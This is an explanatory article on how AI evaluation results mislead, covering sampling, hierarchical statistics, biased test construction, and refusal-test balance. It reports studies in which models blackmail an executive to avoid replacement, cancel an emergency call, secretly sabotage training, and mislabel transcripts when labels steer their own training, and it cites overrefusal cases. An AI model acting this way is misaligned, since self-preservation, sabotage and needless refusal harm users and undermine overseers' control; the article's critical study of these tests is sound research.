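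The Bayesian model in that simulation is an example of a *hierarchical* model, which estimates the overall rate and the differences between scenarios together. A simple one for the invented test would be

logit(p_i) = μ + u_i, with u_i drawn from Normal(0, τ²)

where p_i is the pass rate of scenario i, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which rates near 100% have room to vary. The overall level is μ, and τ measures how much scenarios differ. Because the model treats τ as unknown, uncertainty about the differences between scenarios carries over into the interval for the overall rate.

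Hierarchical models also pull each scenario's estimate towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a scenario passed one of its ten runs in a test where the average pass rate was 95%. If ρ is 0.8, a basic hierarchical model estimates that scenario's true pass rate at 12%, because scenarios differ a great deal and the poor result is probably real. If ρ is 0.1, the estimate is 50%, because such an extreme scenario would be surprising and bad luck probably explains part of the result.

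Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer a general version in *HiBayES*, with free software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their statistical models can nest repeats within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains. They designed the method partly for tests with fewer than 20 data points, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. However, the analyst has to choose prior distributions and check that the fitting procedure has worked. With a handful of scenarios, the prior for τ can affect the answer considerably, so an author should report it.

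*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. Methods that ignored the clusters in the data gave biased estimates, which could make two models appear to differ when they did not. A bootstrap that resampled whole clusters avoided this problem, but on an agent benchmark its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's. The paper also notes that AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models. Among simpler tools, the evalstats software provides intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo acknowledges that the paper on it reports no validation of them.

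### Agents that repeat themselves on one task only

A model can also work similarly each time it attempts one task and quite differently on another task. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, looked for this pattern in 9,191 recorded attempts by six agent systems to solve software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark.

They described each attempt by 12 features, such as the number of steps, how often errors occurred, and the share of steps spent searching, viewing or editing files. They then trained a classifier to predict from these features whether an attempt had succeeded, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, which gave every attempt a list of 12 numbers. Two attempts have a similarity of 1 if the features affected their predictions in the same directions and proportions, and about 0 if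 the patterns are unrelated. A system's consistency is the average similarity between pairs of its attempts. The across-task figure uses all pairs, and the within-task figure uses only pairs of attempts at the same problem, for problems with at least three attempts.

| System | Attempts | Across tasks | Within a task | Problems behind the within-task figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 0.833 | 0.807 | 60 |
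| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 0.766 | 0.564 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 0.814 | 0.897 | 4 |
| Llama-405B agent | 1,191 | 0.071 | 0.348 | 100 |
| Llama-70B agent | 2,000 | 0.065 | 0.305 | 132 |
| Llama-8B agent | 2,000 | 0.086 | 0.319 | 261 |

The three Llama agents were four to five times as consistent within a task as across tasks. A developer who tested one of them by repeating a few problems would therefore overestimate how consistently it works on new ones, although even a score of 0.35 is not high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as consistent across tasks as within them. Consistency also did not predict success, since GPT-4o solved 25% of its problems and the Llama-405B agent solved 26%.

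The size of these gaps depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the classifier, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the divide between the Llama agents and the others disappeared. The classifier scored only 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The Llama agents also shared the same control software, which might account for some of their behaviour. The features describe the outward shape of an attempt, so they cannot show whether the agent diagnosed the bug correctly.

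Claude 3.7 Sonnet's within-task score is lower than its across-task score, which is odd because attempts at the same problem should normally be at least as alike as attempts at different problems. The 60 problems with three or more attempts may not be typical of the rest. The confidence intervals for the across-task scores are probably too narrow, because Banerjee and Raichura resampled individual attempts as if attempts at the same problem were independent. For the within-task scores, they correctly resampled whole problems.

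The finding about the Llama agents is the best supported because it appears in three systems, with at least 100 problems for each. It covers only one kind of work and older models, but it is enough to show that repeating one task may not reveal how an agent will behave on other tasks.

### Two hundred conversations between copies of Claude

A well-known example of near-perfect consistency comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its testing of the model. Researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other, with minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. In a word count of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long, "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average.

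The word appears about 19,000 times across the 200 conversations, but those uses are not 19,000 independent observations. The conversations are a much better unit because each one started afresh, and they leave little doubt about what happens in this setting. If all 200 had started from one prompt, the exact 95% confidence interval for how often that prompt leads to the word would have a lower bound of 98.2%.

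All 200 conversations had the same basic situation, with no task, no human user and permission to do anything. The opening instructions varied, but the card quotes only two of them and does not give the total number. Varying the wording helps show that the result does not depend on one phrase, but it does not add other kinds of conversation. For a claim about how Claude Opus 4 behaves in general, the 200 conversations are close to 200 runs of one scenario.

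The card also reports automated alignment tests in which Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns, with mystical language and expressions of cosmic unity. This figure is not directly comparable to the 90–100%, which counts talk about consciousness, an earlier stage of the drift. Most of the open-ended conversations had reached the later stage by turn 30, so the fair comparison is between "most" and about one in eight. One in eight is still remarkable for a model with a task, and it shows that the tendency was not confined to open-ended conversations.

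A small change to the open-ended setting, letting the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, also changed the result. They stopped after about seven turns, typically before the mystical stage, though they still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely.

Anthropic also screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an intermediate version of the model for signs of strong emotion. Of the 1,787 conversations flagged for extreme happiness, 3.87% (about 69) were grouped under philosophical exploration of consciousness. Because the screen selected for emotion, this percentage does not estimate how often consciousness came up in conversations with users overall.

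The high figure therefore generalises to other conversations in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 have no task and similar instructions, but not to all Claude models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports on 200 open-ended conversations per model, again of 30 turns, with varied phrasings of the opening instruction. It uses a stricter measure, the main topic of each conversation. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to the same generation as Opus 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

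## How the author of a test set shapes its result

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a random sample of scenarios, but not for an author unintentionally choosing favourable ones. The 20 scenarios in the invented test were not a random sample, because one person thought them up and probably discarded others. Several ordinary habits can raise the figure even when the author is honest.

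### A pilot that keeps only the successes

Suppose an assistant keeps its stated values in 70% of the scenarios an author might write, and that in each scenario it either always keeps them or always breaks them. The author drafts 30 scenarios and runs each one once as a pilot, to check that it "works". The assistant behaves as expected in 21 of them. The author concludes that the other nine were confusing and drops them. The author then runs the remaining 21 ten times each, and the assistant keeps its values in all 210 runs.

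The assistant scores 100%, although its true rate is 70%. If the 210 runs count as independent, the exact 95% interval starts at 98.3%. Counting only the 21 scenarios is more cautious, but that interval still starts at 83.9%, well above 70%. If the author had written 21 new scenarios and kept them all, the chance of a perfect score would have been about 1 in 1,800. Running the 21 selected scenarios more often would not expose the problem, because the assistant had already passed them in the pilot.

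The size of the bias depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A scenario with a long-run pass rate of x survives the pilot with probability x, and then passes each later run with probability x. The average pass rate among the survivors is therefore the mean of x² divided by the mean of x. If p is the overall pass rate, the variance of x is ρp(1 − p), so the mean of x² is p² + ρp(1 − p), and dividing by p gives

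p + ρ(1 − p)

When p is 70% and ρ is 0, the survivors score 70% on fresh runs, because they passed the pilot by chance. They score 82% when ρ is 0.4, 94% when it is 0.8 and 100% when it is 1. The more repeatable a model's behaviour is within a scenario, the more a pilot of this kind inflates the score.

The suspicious author can make the same mistake by dropping every scenario in which the assistant told the truth, on the grounds that the temptation was too weak. (Researchers also write scenarios to provoke misconduct on purpose, which is legitimate if they describe the result that way.)

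Ordinary use of an assistant can serve as an informal pilot. Someone who has used one for months knows which requests it handles well and could easily think of those first when writing test scenarios. This selection leaves no record, because the author never drops a scenario.

### Repairing, tuning, copying and stopping

Real test sets contain faulty items, and authors usually find them by looking at failures. Suppose the invented author began with 25 scenarios, of which the assistant passed 19, or 76%. The author rereads the six failures, decides that five were ambiguous and removes them, which leaves 19 passes in 20, or 95%. Each removal may be justified, but any equally ambiguous scenarios among the 19 passes stay in because the author did not reread them.

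Repairing a test can change its scores substantially. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a change to less restrictive control software, the score was 95%. The faults were real, so 42% was a poor estimate of the model's ability. But a low score is more likely than a high one to prompt a search for faults, and some faults raise scores. Anthropic also mentions tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. These tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that ignored the stated goal did better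 than models that followed it.

An author can check for many of these faults before running the test on any model. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that it can be passed, and treating a task as sound only if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

Tuning the system prompt on the test scenarios also inflates scores. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 80%, and the author tries ten versions of the prompt, none of which makes any real difference, and reports the best result. If the ten scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 19 out of 20 is 51%, compared with 7% for a single version. The real chance is somewhat lower because all ten versions face the same scenarios, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. But authors usually change a prompt by reading a failure and adding a sentence that fixes it, which improves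 the score on that scenario and may do nothing for others. Careful authors therefore set aside some scenarios that they never use for tuning.

Near-duplicates make a sample less informative, as the design effect showed, and they can also change the score. Suppose the assistant passes eight of an author's first ten scenarios. To enlarge the test, the author writes three variants of each scenario that gave a clear, interesting result, which happen to be the eight passes. If the assistant passes all the variants too, the score rises from 8 out of 10 (80%) to 32 out of 34 (94%), even though the added scenarios test no new ideas.

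The choice of when to stop adding scenarios also affects the result. Suppose an assistant has a true rate of 90% and an author adds new scenarios one at a time. From the twentieth onwards, the author checks the running score, stops as soon as it is at least 95%, and gives up after 100 scenarios. This author could report 95% or more in 45% of attempts. Most of these attempts would end at the first check, since a fixed test of 20 scenarios would reach 95% in 39% of attempts. A fixed test of 100 would do so in only 6%.

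Psychologists and statisticians call these habits *p-hacking*, which is trying out analyses until one gives an impressive result, and *HARKing*, or "hypothesising after the results are known". Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, applies both terms to how people judge language models, and argues that people who don't set criteria in advance adapt their expectations to whatever results they get. Lampa also says that unplanned exploration is a good source of hypotheses. The pilot with 30 scenarios would have been useful for this. It found nine situations in which the assistant broke its values, and the author learned more from those than from the 210 runs that followed.

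### The prime-number test

A test set can also mislead when every item in it has the same correct answer. In the best-known example, from July 2023, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether a number was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

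Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and the paper seemed to confirm their suspicion. The test used 500 different numbers, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* correctly reported. Fortune (2023) reported the result as if the researchers had asked about one number, 17077, repeatedly, which would have been a single scenario run many times. The sample of 500 was large enough to rule out chance. The Wilson interval around the March score runs from 95.9% to 98.6%, far above 2.4%.

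The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found the flaw and explained it in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* on AI as Normal Technology. All 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in the same range. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction, which is why its accuracy on the primes had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%.

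A model that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, regardless of the number, will score 97.6% on primes, 2.4% on composites and 50% on an even mix. A model that answers "prime" 2.4% of the time, regardless of the number, will also score 50% on the mix. Neither model can tell primes from composites, but their scores on a test made only of primes will differ by 95 points. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the models' reasoning and found an example in which GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to try, then gave an answer without trying any.

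Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and added composite numbers. In the revised version, they report that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

| Test numbers | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (Chen and colleagues, first version) | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| 500 composites with no factor below 30 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Almost always wrong | Almost always right |
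| Primes and composites (Chen and colleagues, revised version) | 84% correct | 51% correct |

A model could get about the June score on an even mix by nearly always answering "composite". The choice of composites probably explains why the March figure suggests real skill and seems to conflict with the middle row. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors so that a model could not succeed by checking the last digit. The revised paper included such numbers, and it cites 16450 and 9175 as ones the March version got right. Between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the original primes, about 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. On an even mix of primes and randomly chosen composites, a model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score 84%, which matches the March figure. The match could be a coincidence, but the March version's mistake on 4323,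 which is 3 × 1441, fits the same pattern.

Both sets of composites were reasonable, but one makes the March version seem usually able to recognise a prime, while the other makes it seem unable to tell primes from composites. Together, the results suggest that it could spot easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

The revised paper also contains a maths test in which the right answer varies. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Accuracy over 500 such questions fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version, and a change from one default answer to another is a less natural explanation for this drop. But those scores come from prompts that told the model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27% and the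 June version 32%. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, even when prompted to. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, and users who relied on the old behaviour had reason to complain, but the results are not evidence that the model had lost an underlying ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn the same distinction between behaviour and capability.

The paper's programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from about half to 10% because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks for the revised paper, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

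### Testing both directions

A test set for a behaviour also needs cases where the behaviour should not appear. If an author claims that an assistant always admits uncertainty, the test needs questions that the assistant can answer with confidence. Otherwise an assistant that replies "I'm not sure" to everything will score 100%. The two kinds of case need separate scores, because one overall percentage depends on how many of each the author included. The average of the two scores is called balanced accuracy, and an assistant that gives the same reply to every question scores 50% on it.

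One-sided tests can also distort the model when developers use them to guide improvements. Anthropic warns that if a team only checks that an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. For its own web search feature, Anthropic tested both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test.

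Tests of refusal especially need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose two assistants each refuse 19 of 20 harmful requests. The first also refuses 18 of 20 harmless requests on the same subjects, and the second refuses one. Their balanced accuracies are 52.5% and 95%, but they would get the same score on a test made only of harmful requests. The harmless requests have to match the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. For example, a request to write a fraudulent email from a bank could be paired with a request for a training slide on how to recognise one. If the harmless requests were all about cooking, an assistant could pass by refusing anything that mentioned a bank.

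In the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, probably because its safety measures had been strengthened, according to the study. The share of 1,506 opinion poll questions it was willing to answer also fell, from about 98% to 22%. This second result suggests that the June version had become more reluctant in general, which the sensitive questions alone do not indicate. However, declining to give an opinion can be reasonable, and the poll questions were not matched to the sensitive ones.

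Overblocking is still a problem in recent products. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that when Claude Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?", its safety filters switched the conversation to a less capable model. The question soon got a normal answer. A test made up entirely of dangerous biology requests could not have revealed this mistake, and filters that made it might have scored well.

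A refusal can also be the wrong response to a risky conversation. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which could do well on a refusal test while failing to direct people in crisis to human help. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for researchers seeking grants, Anthropic therefore asks for tests that count both harmful compliance and excessive refusal as failures, and lists one-sided sets of cases as a common fault. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that even an accurate refusal rate is only a proxy for real-world harm. For example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

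### Why authors still need to write their own tests

A self-designed test can still be useful, and it is often the only option, because nobody else has a test for a newly discovered behaviour. A recent example is emergent misalignment, in which a model that has had extra training on a narrow task, such as giving risky financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, using eight open-ended questions and another 48 that they had pre-registered (put on record before running the test). Other researchers then adopted the questions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used all 56 and collected 1,000 responses to each.

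The 56,000 responses still covered only 56 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that most studies of emergent misalignment use about fifty questions or fewer, some fewer than ten, and that the measured rate depends on which questions they choose. It also shows that models with the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions can misbehave in different ways. The paper introduces a broader test with matched harmless controls. A small self-designed test worked well for showing that emergent misalignment exists, but it was less suited to comparing how much of it different models had.

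The designer may also know best what could produce a misleading pass. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. To think of that check, someone has to know what a chest drain is for. For similar reasons, Anthropic wants the people closest to a product's users, including salespeople, to contribute test cases, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. A set drawn from past failures is also less likely to overstate the model's performance than one drawn from its successes.

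Private scenarios are also less likely to leak into a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor with problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later. It had probably memorised the older ones. Developers often don't say whether test data overlaps with training data. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues also cite, they had reported on this for only 9 of 30 models.

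Keeping a test set secret, however, makes its flaws harder for outsiders to find. Narayanan and Kapoor could find the flaw in the prime-number test because Chen and colleagues had made their experiments easy to reproduce. If the 500 numbers had been private, readers would have seen only a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. Eriksson and colleagues cite a review of 24 leading language model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for replicating the results.

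Developers can exchange tests to get some outside scrutiny without publishing their scenarios. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI valued the chance to see its models in scenarios that its own staff had not written.

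## Scenarios built to bring a behaviour out

Researchers often write scenarios specifically to make a model misbehave. If the model does, they have an *existence proof*, which shows that the behaviour can occur. One run in which the model blackmails someone refutes the claim "this model never blackmails anyone", however many clean runs follow, but it is not enough to estimate how often the model does this.

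The rate in ordinary use depends on how common each kind of situation is as well as on what the model does in it:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of situation of (how common it is × how often the model misbehaves in it)

Suppose a model blackmails someone in 96% of situations of a particular kind. If that kind of situation comes up in one conversation in ten million, it leads to blackmail in about one conversation in every 10.4 million. If it comes up in one conversation in a thousand, it leads to blackmail in about one in every 1,040. A test built around the situation measures the 96% but not how often the situation comes up.

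### The 96% blackmail rate

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which models acting as agents harm the organisation they work for. A team led by Aengus Lynch put 16 models from seven developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model, and that Kyle was having an affair.

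The scenario also ruled out milder responses. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the emails indicated that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. Claude Sonnet 3.7 graded the responses, and a pattern-matching program checked the email addresses and looked for threatening words. A run counted as blackmail only if it met both tests.

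The team ran the scenario 100 times per model. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Simon Willison reproduces Anthropic's headline chart, which shows five of the 16 models. He also reproduces a chart for a scenario in which Kyle is stuck in a dangerously hot server room and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services.

| Model | Blackmail | 95% Wilson interval for blackmail | Cancelled the emergency call |
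|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 90.2% to 98.4% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 70.0% to 85.8% | 94% |

A hundred runs are enough to show that Claude Opus 4 would almost certainly blackmail Kyle in most further runs of this scenario. But the interval applies only to this scenario, because repeated runs of one scenario provide little evidence about others. The last column shows how much the scenario matters. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of the five models but the highest rate of cancelling the call.

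The study had three main scenarios. In the third, corporate espionage, the model could leak secret plans to a competitor that shared its goal. The team varied the model's goal and the threat to it within these scenarios, but the 96% figure comes from one scenario.

The scenario also came from a long search. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the commentator Zvi quotes Lynch's account of working through hundreds of prompts to make Claude blackmail someone, adding details until harm looked like the only option left. The team kept the prompts that made the model fail, the reverse of a pilot that keeps only the successes. This is a sensible way to find a failure, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how the model behaves in situations that weren't selected this way.

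Lynch reported that the team had tuned the prompts only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the same wording also produced blackmail in models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The tuning therefore does not explain those models' high rates, which are good evidence that the scenario does not merely exploit a quirk of Claude. Zvi reasonably puts a lot of weight on this. But the models were all tested in one situation, so the results do not show how consistently any one model would behave across many situations.

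### What the control conditions established

A *control condition* is a matched version of a test without the factor thought to cause the behaviour. The blackmail study had several. *Good Models, Bad Choices* reports that when the team removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception. The Decoder reports that many models still chose blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company's goals. The models therefore didn't send threats every time they had an email account, but a threat of replacement could be enough on its own to make them do so.

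The emergency scenario had a stricter control. The team removed any motive for killing Kyle and excluded every model that still cancelled the call more than 1% of the time. Without this step, a model that misunderstood the alert system would have appeared to kill Kyle deliberately.

The team also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The conclusion may not have caused this difference, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself concluded, and something else in its reasoning might have influenced both the conclusion and the choice. Both figures are far below 96%, so having to consider the question probably changed the behaviour too.

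These controls help to identify what triggers blackmail inside the fictional company, but they don't make the company more like a real workplace, as Anthropic acknowledged. In the Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, Nolan (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use. It noted that the prompts placed a lot of important information side by side, which might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model uses the affair because details mentioned in a story usually matter to the plot.

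Some accounts of the research conveyed its caveats better than others. Nolan put the 96% in the headline and the forced choice in the text. Salib's legal commentary *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) described the research as testing models' *propensity* to carry out malicious plans to ensure their own survival. That description is accurate for the fictional company, but a reader could easily take "propensity" to mean a general tendency.

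### One model, six blackmail rates

Later tests show how far a single model's rate depends on the set-up. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario on 22 models, 100 times per condition, with GPT-4o as the grader. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a simplified version and one about bribery instead of an affair. All three projects tested GPT-4.1.

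| Test | Condition | GPT-4.1's blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study | Original scenario | 80% |
| *From 8B to Frontier* | Rerun of the original scenario | 91% |
| *From 8B to Frontier* | Model told that a compliance team will review its actions | 71% |
| *From 8B to Frontier* | Model told not to jeopardise human safety | 9% |
| *Simple Role Assignment* | Simplified affair scenario | 65% |
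| *Simple Role Assignment* | Bribery scenario | 36% |

The 80% and the 91% differ by more than chance would usually produce. If the true rates were equal, two samples of 100 would differ this much only about 3% of the time. The rerun used different software and a different grader, and either could explain the gap. The other differences are larger, and adding one instruction about safety cut the rate by 82 points. A company that asks how often GPT-4.1 blackmails people therefore has to specify the instructions the model is given.

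Claude Opus 4 also has more than one published blackmail rate. In an earlier version of the test, described in its system card, it chose blackmail 84% of the time, as Shibu reported in May 2025 in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut*.

The behaviour can persist when the scenario is changed. The blogger Nostalgebraist, who had called the study "deeply, offensively unserious work", rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic and to remove elements that might justify the model's actions. In the result Zvi quotes, Claude Opus 4 "still very often misbehaves strategically to preserve itself". Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's own results. Critics also suspected a line in the instructions that hinted at self-preservation. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without it. If so, the line wasn't necessary, but his reply doesn't establish how much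 it raised the rate.

### The comparison with ape language

The blackmail study belongs to a wider field that looks for *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this field in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

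In early research with apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". But the researchers were close to their animals, wanted them to succeed and remembered the best moments. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was the same request for an orange, repeated. Terrace had begun as a believer, but his published analysis led funders to withdraw from the field.

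Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. Their main example is a story from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, in which the model pretended to be blind so that a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. Without the full prompts and transcript, readers can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

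Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a proper control or a mundane alternative explanation to test against. One study instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, found that they gave more wrong answers than models instructed to answer correctly, and drew conclusions about models hiding their abilities. The result is equally consistent with models following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running such tests with a harmless cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down might be doing the same thing.

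The criticism most relevant to the blackmail study is about contrived *vignettes*, short fictional situations researchers give to models. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such a study shows a model can behave unethically. They argue that it reveals little about the model's propensity to do so, or about how common the behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the model would act the same way in a less contrived situation. The trainers' prompts to Nim created the same problem, because they partly supplied the behaviour the researchers were looking for.

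Finally, they criticise mentalistic language, such as Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. Wording affects how far readers generalise. "The model blackmails people to protect itself" suggests what it will do in other situations, unlike "the model sent a threat in 96 of 100 runs of this scenario".

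The charges do not fit every study equally well, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge. The blackmail study had 100 runs for each rate, published code and control conditions, so it was not an anecdote. Its weak point is generalising from the scenario to real use. Fixing that would have taken a set of scenarios that resembles the situations agents actually meet, not more runs or better controls.

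### Red-teaming and the need for controls

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed the paper and accepted much of it. He agreed that claims about how likely a failure is need controls and repeatable measurements. He considered the controls essential because a researcher can easily make a model show almost any tendency by instructing it to.

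Hubinger argued that other kinds of research need controls less. One clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model is *capable* of a sophisticated action, provided that luck could not have produced it. He thought controls mattered least in red-teaming, where researchers try to break a system's safeguards. A red team tries to refute a universal claim, such as "the model always follows its specification", and one counterexample is enough to do that. Hubinger placed the blackmail study in this category. He rejected the suggestion that the researchers had merely "admitted" the artificial set-up in an appendix, since they had stated it prominently wherever they discussed the work.

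He was much less sympathetic on language. He replied that if a model can play a character with beliefs and desires, it is appropriate to describe the character in those terms. The default assistant is the character that matters most for safety, because it is the one people usually interact with.

Hubinger is right that a red team doesn't need a representative scenario, and the record supports his claim that the caveats were prominent. But a red team doesn't need a percentage either, because one transcript of Claude Opus 4 blackmailing Kyle would refute the claim that the model never blackmails anyone as well as 96 would. Repeated runs are still useful for ruling out a freak result and comparing conditions, such as the gap between 55% and 6.5%. However, many readers will interpret a chart that ranks models by blackmail rate as a measure of propensity, and by Hubinger's own standard that interpretation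 needs more support.

Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that existence proofs show which threats the field should consider, while estimates of propensity, combined with the harm each threat could do, show how serious each one is and so where to send researchers and money. If a test can't separate malicious behaviour from something more benign, such as following instructions, and researchers still report a high propensity, the field will devote too much to that threat and too little to others.

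One counterargument is that frightening demonstrations attract new money and talent. Mayne expects them to attract more than they misdirect, but thinks they also do other harm. Exaggerated rates can damage the field's credibility. The new money tends to go to the threat in the demonstration and is slow to move elsewhere. Poor measurements also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked, which matters for the blackmail test because developers now cite falling scores on it as evidence of progress.

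Lynch's later work, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), deals with some of these problems. It describes new scenarios in which agents sabotage code or help to conceal fraud. The team ran each scenario 20 times per model and published Wilson intervals, warning that 20 runs can establish that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank the models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 runs (Wilson interval 34% to 74%), while ten of the other models never did so in 200 combined runs. However, the team had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail.

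### Controls that isolate a cause

The same work includes an experiment that varies a single sentence in the prompt. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The models had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, and the right answer was always "non-compliant". In the standard condition, the models were told that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train future models not to behave that way. In the reversed condition, they were told that developers would use compliant transcripts to train against compliance. A third version left the sentence out.

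| Judge | Wrong labels, standard | Wrong labels, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

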